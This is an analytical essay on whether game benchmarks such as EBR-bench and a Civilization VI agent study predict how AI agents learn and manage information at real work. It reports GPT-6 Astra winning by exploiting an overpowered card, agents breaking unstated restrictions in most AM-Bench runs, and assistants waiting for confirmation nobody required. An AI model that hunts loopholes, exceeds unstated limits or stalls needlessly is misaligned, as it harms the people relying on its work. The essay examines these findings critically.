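At the end of July, learning scores were zero or negative, meaning practice had not helped. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. The claim in the title of Epoch's July report, that AI doesn't get better with practice, was out of date within about three months. Further practice made little difference, and Epoch stopped running 18 playthroughs because the results didn't justify the cost.

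Evidence from other games on how well models learn from experience is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, whose small games come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a model needs to solve a game. But the games are closed puzzles in which the same move always has the same result, and the organizers warn that they don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

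*LLMs battle in RTS code & Benchmarks*, a February 2026 news summary, describes a contest in which a Gemini model won about 70% of its matches in the first round and about 15% in later ones. The organizers blamed the amount of earlier match history in the model's instructions. If the other models improved their programs between rounds, Gemini may also have won less often because its opponents learned faster. A player's win rate can fall even while it improves if its opponents are changing too. EBR-bench avoids this problem by using a fixed list of objectives.

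### The card that solved the game

GPT-6 Astra did much better at Earthborne Rangers than any earlier model. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen report in Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (October 2026) that it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this "a creative way to break" the benchmark. The card let a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently, two of the main skills Epoch wanted to test. Epoch banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the rulebook and other reference material agents can read.

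Astra broke no rules. The best human player in Epoch's study had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without realizing how powerful it was. Finding such a strategy is part of being good at a game. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can find the best strategy should leave the card in the game.

The case for the ban is that the score had come to depend on finding one card. Two models could be equally good at planning a route and managing their resources, yet one might score 21 and the other 10 because only one had found it. Once a guide to the trick appeared online, later models could also get a perfect score by remembering what they had read about it, even though the game is obscure.

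Epoch found that the ban didn't significantly change the scores of several other leading models, so it kept most of the older results on the same leaderboard. It now reports Astra's score without the card. Since Astra's release, the best models have done better on average than the median person in Epoch's study, and have occasionally matched the top human players. Thirteen people completed that study, which paid $30 an hour plus a bonus for a high score.

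The perfect scores don't by themselves show that Astra learned from practice. An agent could learn the trick from play, for example by discovering it by accident on its seventh playthrough, but it could also work it out by reading the list of cards before its first. Comparing runs with and without practice would help to tell these cases apart. Epoch continues to run new models with the card as a side experiment.

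### From learning a game to learning a job

Epoch justifies using a game by arguing that a system that can pick up unfamiliar tasks could learn "on the job" even if it started badly. It argues that the core activity of figuring something out from scratch is similar in a game, a new job or a new piece of science.

The argument is stronger for EBR-bench than for an ordinary Civilization score. Its learning score subtracts what the model could already do, so a model gains no advantage from starting out better at card games. The objectives are also partly hidden, so the agent has to discover what counts. Some of the mistakes agents make in the game would plausibly occur in office work too. For example, an agent that leaves contradictory notes about fatigue may also leave contradictory notes about which customers receive a discount.

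Learning a job differs from learning a game in other ways. Earthborne Rangers lets an agent replay the same five days after a bad decision, but an account manager who mishandles a contract renewal can't repeat the conversation, and next month's customer may want something else. The game also applies its rules consistently, while a supervisor may praise a report in March and complain about a similar one in June. New employees learn much of their job by watching colleagues or being corrected by them, and an agent playing alone has no colleagues to learn from.

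EBR-bench is therefore a reasonable proxy for one part of learning a job, which is keeping useful notes from repeated attempts and acting on them. A model that can't do this in a game will probably struggle to do it at work. Even with this skill, a model may fail to learn a job where attempts are costly, feedback is vague and the task keeps changing.

Epoch has also tested models on its own work, but those tests could not settle the question. Mantell and Stewart gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about the same information a new employee would get. None reliably met Epoch's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found the same in November for those two newer models and four others. Each model had only one attempt per task in Mantell and Stewart's October test, so the results show how well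 the models did at first, not how much they would have improved with a month of corrections.

A direct test would give the same models a series of similar work tasks, with notes and feedback, and check whether those that improve most at the game also improve most at work. It would need many models because learning scores are noisy. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the two have in common but keeps the luck in both. If two scores are equally reliable and vary equally between models, the reliability of their difference is:

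reliability of difference = (reliability of each score − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If each score had a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlated at 0.6, their difference would have a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the apparent variation in how much the models learned would be luck.

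## Hidden information and the need to ask

*Partial observability* means having to act without seeing everything that matters to the decision. Civilization players and account managers both face this.

Acting well in this situation takes a running estimate of whatever is out of sight. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is preparing to attack. A scout then sees soldiers gathering near the border, which happens before 60% of attacks but only 10% of the time otherwise. The new estimate is:

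P(attack) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The player should probably build walls, and update from 60% when the next piece of evidence arrives. Agents built on language models usually work from a growing log of what they have seen and done. *EgoUseBench* (2026) and other recent tests show how often they act on a guess, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that reasoning over such a log cannot replace a proper running estimate. That claim is probably too strong, because a model can write an estimate in its notes, though an ordinary harness doesn't require it to.

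### Facts to infer and facts to look up

No tool in Civilization reveals whether a neighbour intends to attack, so a player has to infer it. Many facts at work also have to be inferred. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated software company and can't look up how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. It has to work these out from cancellations, support tickets and social media posts, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

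Other facts stay hidden only until the agent asks for them. In Civilization VI, one command shows how close each rival is to each kind of victory. The agent has to think of running that command, but it doesn't have to infer anything.

A final score mixes these abilities. An agent that loses to a surprise invasion may have misread the signs or never looked for them. Andrews and colleagues designed the Civilization VI study so that researchers could tell these failures apart.

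### What the agents could see

Of the study's 76 tools, 27 only report on the game. The same question in the same position always gets the same reply, and the game logs show whether an agent asked for a fact that was available. All the agents received a playbook containing the warning "You only know what you explicitly query."

According to Glama's *civ6-mcp*, a listing of the tools, the software reports some news without being asked whenever an agent ends its turn, including damaged units, finished buildings and threats near the agent's cities. The listing does not include a rival's progress towards victory among these reports.

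In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson uses the term "sensorium effect" for the difficulty agents face because they have to request each piece of information, while a human player sees the map, the notifications and the moving armies at a glance. This explains well why an agent misses an army near a city, but less well why it misses a rival's victory, because human players also have to open a panel to compare progress. Civilization Wiki's *Victory (Civ6)* notes that Civilization VI, unlike Civilization V, doesn't announce when a rival reaches a major milestone, so a person who never opened the panel could miss the rival's progress too.

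### Twenty-three games

The researchers ran the games in April 2026. Nineteen were on an ordinary map at moderate difficulty. The other four were on a smaller, snowflake-shaped map at a higher difficulty, where only a military victory counted.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns | Commitments carried out within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
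| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Too few to measure |

All three wins were science victories on the ordinary map. If all four models were equally good, luck alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). Final scores didn't distinguish the models either.

Andrews and colleagues also checked 13 measures for consistent differences between models on the ordinary map. The clearest difference was in how much of the map an agent had explored by turn 100. Differences between models accounted for about 72% of the variation in exploration, but roughly none of the variation in final scores or numbers of cities. Some models may have a more lasting tendency to seek out information than to win. But with 13 independent measures, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 8%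 of the time, and the researchers treat it as a lead to follow up.

### How often agents looked

To measure how much attention agents paid to the wider game, the researchers calculated a *proactive monitoring rate*:

monitoring rate = calls to strategic monitoring tools / all calls except routine ones such as ending a turn

Agents used monitoring tools, including those that report on diplomacy and progress towards victory, at rates of 0.96% to 2.13% across the four models. They spent most of their calls on moving units, managing cities and reading about the immediate situation.

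A monitoring rate of 1% doesn't by itself show that agents were neglecting anything. The playbook suggests checking diplomacy, victory progress and the spread of religion every 20 turns, or 45 checks in a 300-turn game. An agent that made exactly those checks in a game of 4,000 calls would have a monitoring rate of about 1.1%. A higher rate could mean that an agent wasted calls on things it already knew.

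Agents checked victory progress every 30 to 75 turns on average, instead of every 20. They didn't check more often near the end of the game, when a rival was more likely to be close to winning.

In all 20 games the models lost, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the agent made no checks during the last 20 turns.

These eight misses are roughly what such infrequent checks would produce. If an agent checks at regular intervals and the game can end at any point between checks, then:

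chance of no check in the last 20 turns = 1 − 20 / turns between checks

This gives 33% for an agent that checks every 30 turns and 73% for one that checks every 75. The observed figure was 40%. The missed warnings therefore mostly result from infrequent checks and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

In the other 12 defeats, the agent checked in time to see the threat but still lost. It may have checked too late to stop the threat, or responded badly.

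### Plans that agents didn't carry out

The playbook also asks agents to write down what they will do over the next five to ten turns. The researchers then checked whether they did it:

follow-through = (commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) / all commitments

RAG@10, short for "reflection–action gap" over ten turns, measures the share of its commitments that an agent carries out, with half credit for those it partly carries out. An agent that made ten commitments, carried out five and partly carried out two would score 60%. Despite the name, a higher score means a smaller gap. Scores ranged from 48.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

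Some commitments may have needed more time. Across the three models, agents had followed through on 40.8% of their commitments after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after 20. Even after 20 turns, there was no sign that agents had started 27.5% of them. One abandoned commitment was "Check victory progress", so that agent had identified the right information to ask for but didn't ask for it.

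The evidence for these figures is fairly thin. They come from a non-random sample of 142 commitments in 13 games. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each commitment had been met, though it agreed with a human on 92 of 100 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest follow-through but the most wins. With so few games this could easily be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that follow-through wins games.

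### The game that ended in a nuclear strike

Wilkinson describes a game in which the agent missed a threat because it didn't look for it. By the middle of the game, the agent was well ahead. It dominated trade, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. But French culture had been spreading to every city on the map for about a hundred turns.

The agent could have found this out with the victory progress tool, which reports on every kind of victory. Under the study's playbook, agents should check all of them, not just the one they are pursuing. An agent that followed the playbook would have checked about five times in those hundred turns. At the rate agents actually checked in the study, it would have done so between one and three times.

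By the time the agent recognized the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop France, and every countermeasure it tried failed. On turn 305, it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block. This suggests that even after the agent recognized the danger, it focused on one threat and missed another.

The nuclear strike shows little about what a model would do with real weapons, since nuclear weapons are a legal move in the game. The hundred turns before it are more relevant to work, because a company can also lose a customer when nobody looks at a report. But this is one game, and Wilkinson probably chose it because it was dramatic. Nobody replayed it with an earlier warning, so we don't know whether the agent would have used it well.

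Other tasks provide better evidence that information is worth less when it arrives late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed important details from instructions and then supplied them at different points while an agent was working. When the missing detail was the goal of the task, agents that received it after a tenth of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, nearly as often as with complete instructions (80%). Agents that received it after 70% of the work did so 39% of the time, no better than those that never received it (40%). Details about where to find data stayed useful for longer, until about halfway through the work.

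These results come from small samples and from models that now have successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they suggest that the timing of checks matters as well as their number. A check that would have saved the game on turn 220 may be useless on turn 300.

### What the study can't show

Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline for how much monitoring to expect, because neither a simple program nor people played through the same tools. A person who had to read the game as text, one request at a time, might also check on rivals only every 50 turns. The built-in AI can't serve as a comparison because it doesn't use the tools.

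The study also doesn't show that more monitoring would have led to more wins. The researchers didn't vary how often agents checked, and agents did check in 12 of the defeats.

The follow-through score also cannot distinguish forgetting a plan from changing it for a good reason. If an agent plans to found a city and barbarians then occupy the site, dropping the plan is sensible, but it lowers the score. Another complication is that the playbook requires plans every turn, so an agent may write down ideas it doesn't consider very important.

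The playbook advised agents to check rather than requiring it. Earlier versions had strict rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn, but the researchers replaced these with gentler advice to give agents more freedom. An agent that checked every 40 turns may have ignored the advice, forgotten it, or decided that it had better uses for its calls. The researchers describe the result as a departure from guidance, not a lack of ability, which seems right.

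### Asking questions at work

Work is harder than the game in some ways. The agents in Civilization VI had a complete list of the questions they could ask, with a description of each one and advice on when to ask the most important ones. An account manager has no such list and may not know, for example, that the finance team keeps a spreadsheet of late payments. They have to suspect a problem before they can look for it.

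The answers are also more reliable in the game. The victory tool reports the game's own records, but a supplier may lie about a delivery date, and a colleague may remember it wrongly. Even well-meaning answers can mislead. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users give agents tasks on a computer, and in 9% of cases the user's reply contradicted the original task. Agents scored 0.14 on average in tasks with a contradictory reply, compared with 0.29 in the others.

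Asking a question in Civilization takes only a little time and money, but at work, a manager who has to answer 30 questions a day will soon stop using the agent. A good employee therefore looks up whatever is on record and asks a person only for the rest. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests this by mixing details that an agent can find in a user's history with details that only the user knows. Even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

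Colleagues in an office volunteer warnings. Someone in support may mention that a customer is angry, or a manager may ask why a report is late. Rivals in Civilization have no reason to help. An agent that rarely checks for problems might therefore do better in an office than in the game, at least if people there notice its mistakes.

### Why the failure might carry over

Despite these differences, an agent's failure to check a rival's progress is probably better evidence of how it would do at work than a win is. A win depends on how strong the opponents were, what the model had read about the game, and luck. Checking takes no skill at Civilization. The agent only has to remember to call a tool, much as it would to look up a customer's account. The task is also unusually easy in the game, and failing an easy version of a task is generally stronger evidence than passing it.

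Agents also fail to obtain information in tests that look more like work. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini in two tests, one using everyday apps and the other simulated household tasks. In 19 of 60 runs, the agent acted before it had the information it needed. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that agents often assume they are starting fresh. For example, they assume a shopping cart is empty when it still contains items from an earlier session.

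In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 20,160 trials, some with incomplete instructions. When the instructions left out restrictions on what agents were allowed to do, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the unstated restrictions in about 95% of runs. Since agents can't follow rules they haven't been told, their failure was that they rarely asked.

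Newer models ask questions only a little more often. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information-gathering tasks, the type of task where users most often left requirements unsaid. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said.

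Success can hide an agent's failure to ask. *EgoUseBench* gave agents ambiguous requests to choose items on websites. Reviewers looked at 78 runs in which the agent ended up with the right item. In 69 of them, at least two items still fit the request when the agent chose, so it had guessed correctly. A company that looked only at results would have thought the agent was reliable. Similarly, a win in Civilization could hide the fact that the agent never looked at its rivals.

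Agents can also fail when they already have the information they need. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants for 60 simulated days. The assistants had to notice problems, such as an insurer demanding a payment that the user had already made, and resolve them before a deadline. In 49.5% of the failures, the assistant had obtained all the key facts in time. Some waited for confirmation that nobody required, and others recorded a problem but did nothing about it. These failures resemble the 12 games of Civilization in which agents saw a rival's threat and still lost.

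The assistants in OptionWorld opened at least one relevant source for 81% to 97% of the problems, depending on the system, but the software gave them a list of the available records each day. Agents may be fairly good at reading what they are shown and much worse at looking for information without a prompt. If so, the failure in Civilization is more likely to reappear in jobs where nobody provides such a list.

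The harness is the main reason to doubt that neglect in Civilization predicts neglect at work. In the incomplete-instruction trials, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The average rate varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. An agent that neglects its rivals in Civilization might therefore check its customer accounts regularly with a different harness. A company could also fix the most obvious cases by having the software fetch a report every Monday, but that works only for questions somebody has thought of in advance, which leaves out many of the important ones.

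### A test that could settle it

None of these studies tested the same models on both Civilization and work tasks, so they don't show whether the models that check least in the game also check least at work. To find out, researchers would first need to determine whether checking matters in the game.

Researchers could randomly divide games into three groups. Agents in the first would play as usual. In the second, the harness would insert the victory report every 20 turns without being asked, and in the third it would only remind the agent to check. If the report helped and the reminder didn't, agents would be failing to look even when prompted. If neither helped, the problem would be how agents use the information, and their low monitoring rates would matter much less. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with their assistants. Supplying missing facts rescued some tasks, while reminders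 sometimes restarted the work, but too late to meet the deadline.

Comparing win rates would be expensive. The agents won 13% of their games, and researchers would need about 140 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%. At the study's prices, each group would cost roughly $4,300 to $32,000. Researchers could save money by starting from saved positions in which a rival's threat has just become visible and recording whether the agent responds.

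The other question is whether the habit of checking for information carries over from the game to work. Researchers could give the same models, with the same kind of harness, simulated customer accounts to manage. A usage report would show that some customers were about to leave, but nobody would tell the models about it. If the models that checked least in Civilization also opened the report least, even after allowing for general ability, that would be evidence that the game measures something useful about work. The evidence would be stronger if training a model to monitor its rivals in the game also led it to open the report.

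Such a study would still need many models, but probably fewer games per model than a study of wins. Each game has only one winner, while a 300-turn game offers 15 scheduled chances to check on rivals. Those chances aren't independent, but together they measure a model's habits more steadily than a single result does. Part of the work needs no new games, because the logs on Hugging Face record every tool call and diary entry, and anyone could use them to check whether agents looked at rivals more often in the three games they won than in the 20 they lost.

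## What work contains that the game leaves out

Agents that fail to check on their rivals would probably overlook things at work too. But a job also makes demands that Civilization doesn't, as the list of duties for general and operations managers helps to show. These managers run a store, a plant or a whole company. The comparison should favour Civilization, because much of their job is dividing up money, people and time.

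### A manager's duties beside a game

The US Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine database describes what people do in each occupation. Its page *General and Operations Managers* lists 17 tasks and rates the importance of each out of 100.

| Task | Importance | In Civilization | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review financial and performance reports | 80 | Present | Reads reports on income and each city's output |
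| Direct budgets | 73 | Present | Divides gold and production among competing uses |
| Recommend sites for new facilities | 45 | Present | Chooses where to found cities |
| Direct production, pricing, sales and distribution | 79 | Altered | Chooses what to produce, but has no customers |
| Manage the movement of goods | 76 | Altered | Sets up trade routes, but makes no deliveries |
| Direct the administration of production | 75 | Altered | Fills each city's production queue |
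| Schedule staff and assign duties | 75 | Altered | Gives orders to units, which always obey |
| Set prices and credit terms | 75 | Altered | Bargains with rivals, but doesn't forecast demand |
| Select, train and evaluate staff | 70 | Altered | Appoints governors whose abilities the game lists |
| Set policies and goals with the board | 69 | Altered | Picks policies alone, from a menu |
| Direct departments such as purchasing | 63 | Altered | Directs research, religion and spies |
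| Monitor suppliers | 61 | Altered | Makes trade deals, which the game carries out |
| Oversee environmental programmes | 53 | Altered | Deals with pollution, in an expansion to the game |
| Plan store layouts | 48 | Altered | Places districts, which produce more in some spots |
| Work on the sales floor | 72 | Absent | Has no customers to serve |
| Plan promotions with other managers | 71 | Absent | Controls everything alone |
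| Develop marketing campaigns | 64 | Absent | Has no product to advertise |

A few of these tasks could be classified differently. Pursuing tourists, for example, could count as marketing. Still, only three tasks are missing altogether, which helps explain why comparisons between the game and management sound plausible. But 11 tasks appear in an altered form that usually leaves out what makes them hard. Writing a staff schedule, for example, is hard because two people want the same week off and a third is thinking of leaving, whereas a unit in Civilization goes wherever the player sends it.

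The task list also understates how much of the job involves other people. In the database's separate ratings of general activities for these managers, communicating with supervisors, colleagues and subordinates scores 84 and maintaining relationships scores 82, compared with 80 for organizing and planning work and 71 for developing objectives and strategies. Civilization mostly exercises planning and strategy.

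Accountants and software maintainers do different tasks from managers, but many occupations share the same skills. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) relies on this overlap to represent a wide range of computer-based jobs with a small set of tasks. Most of the differences between Civilization and management therefore matter for other jobs too.

### Goals and rules

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) defines a game as a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and at least one function that assigns rewards to states. Work often lacks such a reward function. If a board asks a manager to "improve customer service", it might want faster replies, fewer complaints or happier large clients, and these can conflict. The board may not know which it wants until it sees a proposal. In the database's survey, 73% of managers said they had a lot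 of freedom to decide their own tasks, priorities and goals.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called problems of this kind "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as chess. A wicked problem has no definitive description, and people learn what it is partly by trying to solve it. It also has no point at which the work is finished. *Position* (2026), which applies the idea to machine learning, concludes that no evaluation can fully assess a solution to a wicked problem, because the solution's consequences may continue indefinitely.

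The ways to win Civilization stay the same throughout a game, but a manager told to cut costs in March may hear in June that the board now cares about growth. Part of the manager's skill is noticing the change and asking whether the cuts should stop.

A player can also look up most of the rules, and in the Civilization VI study by Andrews and colleagues, the software estimates the result of an attack when the agent orders one. In their example, it predicted about 45 points of damage and the archer dealt 47. A manager who wants to raise prices has to try the increase in a few shops to learn its effect, which may change when a competitor responds.

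### Human judgement and unwritten knowledge

Civilization's software determines who has won. At work, people decide whether a report is good, and they may disagree or be unable to explain their standards. A correct report can fail because it is too long for the director who asked for it.

Some tests do use human standards. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt paid freelance projects and succeed only if their work is good enough for a professional. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% by mid-2026. Some of the failures may have been technical errors, so the results don't show how much human taste matters.

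Meeting people's standards often takes *tacit knowledge*, which experienced people have but haven't written down. An account manager may know that one client reads only the first page, or that sales figures always dip in August because a large customer closes for the month. In contrast, much of what a good Civilization player knows is in published guides, and Andrews and colleagues added a playbook they had refined over ten games.

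### Cooperation and trust

Civilization VI includes diplomacy, but it represents trust as a sum of points. One of the study's sample reports shows Babylon as friendly towards the agent at +12, made up of +6 for sending a delegation, +3 for opening borders and +3 for having a strong army, which Babylon's ruler admires. An agent that wants a better relationship can look for another way to add points.

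At work, nobody can see a running total of how much their colleagues trust them. A colleague who catches an agent in one false statement may start checking everything it does without saying so, and the checking could take more time than the agent saves. Trust also matters more in a job because the work depends on it, whereas a Civilization player never has to persuade their own generals. Of the managers surveyed, 79% called working with a team extremely important, and 86% had face-to-face discussions every day.

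### Exploits and lasting harm

A player may do anything the software allows, as GPT-6 Astra did with the overpowered card in Earthborne Rangers. At work, a gap in the expenses system might let people claim the same train fare twice, but an employee who used it would be guilty of misconduct.

If an agent wins partly because it searches hard for loopholes, the same habit could make it a worse employee, so better play could go with worse work. Most managers would have a lot to lose from hiring such an agent, since 61% of those surveyed said they had very high responsibility for other people's health and safety. A Civilization player can let a city starve to finish a wonder sooner without answering to an inspector.

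Losing a game also does little lasting harm. Some choices, such as where to found a city, are permanent within a game, but the tools in the Civilization VI study include commands to save the game and load an earlier position. Even without these commands, researchers can start a new game. Rittel and Webber describe every attempt at a wicked problem as a "one-shot operation", because people have to live with the results.

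This affects which strategy is best. Suppose a bold plan succeeds 60% of the time and a cautious one 50%. In a game where only winning counts, the bold plan is better. Now suppose that in a company either plan would earn $1 million if it succeeded, but that failure would cost $5 million with the bold plan and $0.5 million with the cautious one:

bold plan: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −$1.4 million on average

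cautious plan: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +$0.25 million on average

A test that counts only wins would select the agent that loses the company money.

Mistakes that can't easily be corrected are more serious in some jobs than in others. When asked how serious such a mistake would be, 25% of managers said very serious and 21% said serious, but 36% said not serious at all.

### What other agent benchmarks cover

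Civilization isn't unusual in leaving out much of a manager's job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford team behind it is separate from the one that wrote NetEase's *Digital Player*.

The researchers used the Department of Labor's database to classify work by field, with 23 families of occupations, and by skill, with 41 skills. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches until further batches added almost nothing new, which left 10,288 tasks in all. GPT-5 then matched each task to every field and skill it involved. Checking how a company has categorized its expenses, for example, counts as both finance and office administration. On a sample of 90 tasks, GPT-5's agreement with human judgements was about 90%.

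Computing and mathematics dominated the agent benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 8,622 examples in this field, which accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of examples and law for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. US employers pay managers about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice what they pay people in computing and mathematics, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*.

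Coverage of skills was just as uneven. Most examples involved getting information or working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by how much each skill matters in each job. Few involved skills used with other people, and The Decoder reports that no tasks covered guiding subordinates or developing teams.

The classification places planning among the "mental processes", separately from managing people. Wang and colleagues include two benchmarks designed specifically to test planning, TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning. By their figures, TravelPlanner covers two of the 23 fields and DeepPlanning covers one.

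The comparison with all US employment is a little unfair to the benchmarks because many jobs consist of physical work that a software agent couldn't do. The figures for management and law are more informative because so much of that work is done on computers. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the convenience of tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results, which benchmark designers prefer.

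None of the 43 benchmarks is a strategy game, and few require planning across many kinds of resources, as Civilization does. These findings give some support to testing agents on the game. But it would do little to fill the gap in skills that involve other people, and like a programming test, it is convenient because its rules are clear and its scoring is automatic.

### Why a test might leave things out

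Every controlled test omits something. If an agent had to deal with vague goals, difficult colleagues and changing rules all at once, researchers would struggle to work out why it failed. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in 1983 by arguing that many aren't meant to predict real-world behaviour and can show what is possible, even if it rarely happens. A game in which an agent carries out one plan over 100 turns would usefully show that it can sustain a plan for that long.

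This defence doesn't help anyone who uses the game to predict performance at work, because Mook sets aside that kind of generalization. Psychologists have found that laboratory results often hold outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a 1999 comparison of laboratory and field research on 38 topics, in which the two largely agreed. Mitchell (2012) repeated the comparison with a larger sample and found that agreement varied considerably between fields of psychology. These studies tested whether something that affects people in the laboratory also affects them outside it. Someone choosing between agents needs to know whether those that do best in one setting also do best in the other, which these studies didn't test.

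Another reply is that researchers can add some of the missing features to the game. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite complete tasks to make the intended result unclear, so that an agent might reasonably prepare something, recommend it or submit it. They reviewed each version and required that no tool reveal the missing goal. In Civilization, a researcher could tell an agent on turn 120 that its government now wants a culture victory, then record how long it takes to change course. The researcher could also forbid certain moves without blocking them and count how often the agent makes them, or judge agents partly by their worst games.

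Tacit knowledge and trust would be harder to add, because they would require people, or convincing simulations of people, who remember how the agent has treated them. With all these additions the game would be close to a simulated company, and it might be easier to build such a simulation from the start.

### Testing AI on all human games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, agree that any single game captures only a fragment of human ability. They propose testing AI on all the games that people could design for one another. They argue that people invent games partly to prepare for life, so the full set should contain the skills that life requires. A system that could learn any game as well as a typical person, with the same amount of practice, would have something close to general human intelligence.

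Their prototype contains 100 short games. They began with 7,500 titles from app stores and kept popular ones that a person could play within a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simplified versions. The researchers played these and had the model correct them. They recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes at a time. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The software paused the game every second so the model could choose its next moves.

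The best model scored 8.5% of what the median person did. This is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The researchers set the median person's score in each game to 100 and gave models at least 1 point. A model that scored 1 in 35 games and 27 in the other 65 would therefore average:

1^0.35 × 27^0.65 ≈ 8.5

Models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they scored 10–30% of the human level. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

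These models are now out of date, and the gap has probably narrowed, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on the small, unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3. The prototype also provides little evidence about long-term planning, since each game lasts two minutes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and want to add longer games and more social ones.

Their argument is a good reason to prefer many games to Civilization alone. A model may do well at one game because its training data included guides to that game or because the harness suits it, and such advantages should matter less across 100 different games. But averaging scores can't make up for what nearly all games leave out. Almost every game has a goal chosen in advance, rules that players can learn and a way to start again. Ying and colleagues also define human games as ones that at least some people enjoy, which probably excludes a good deal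 of work, such as chasing a supplier for a missing invoice.

### Success and failure

These differences weaken good results as evidence more than bad ones. If a job requires an ability that the game also tests, an agent can't do the job more often than it shows that ability. Suppose a job requires sticking to a plan and doing five other things that the game leaves out. An agent that sticks to its plan 90% of the time and does each of the other things 80% of the time will do the job about 29% of the time, if these are independent (0.9 × 0.8⁵). An agent that sticks to its plan only 30% of the time can't do the job more than 30% of the time, however good it is at everything else.

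Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the job, because the agent may still fail at something the game didn't test. Failure can be stronger evidence that it can't, but only if the job requires the same ability and the game didn't make that ability harder to show. Several of the differences between the game and the job weaken inferences from failure too.

| Difference | Weakens inference from success? | Weakens inference from failure? |
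|---|---|---|
| Goals are unclear or change | Yes | Little: an agent that can't pursue a fixed goal will probably struggle with a changing one |
| People must discover the rules | Yes | Little: known rules make planning easier |
| People judge the results | Yes | Yes: a poor player may write excellent reports |
| Much knowledge is tacit | Yes | Little: written guides should have helped the agent |
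| Work depends on cooperation and trust | Yes | Yes: colleagues may catch mistakes that rivals would punish |
| Law and morality set limits | Yes: the agent may have won through an exploit | Yes: it may have lost by refusing to use one |
| Harm can be permanent | Yes: the agent may have won by gambling | Yes: it may have lost through caution that a company would want |

A lost game is only weak evidence against an agent, because scruples or caution may explain the loss. A specific failure, such as repeatedly abandoning its own plans for no good reason, is stronger evidence because scruples and caution are unlikely to explain it.

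## Whether good Civilization players make good managers

A list of tasks can show what Civilization leaves out of a manager's job, but not how much the omissions matter. People who play strategy games and also have jobs can provide some evidence on this. If the game left out most of what makes a good manager, its best players would be no better at managing than its worst.

### Forty students and a month of practice

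Alexander Simons and three colleagues used Civilization V to test whether good players make good managers in *Good gamers, good managers?* (2020). Game World Observer reports that 50 German-speaking business students, with an average age of 24, volunteered. They had a month to learn the game, and ten dropped out. The other 40 played ten four-hour matches, with four people in each. Everyone led the same civilization on the same kind of map and used an anonymous account.

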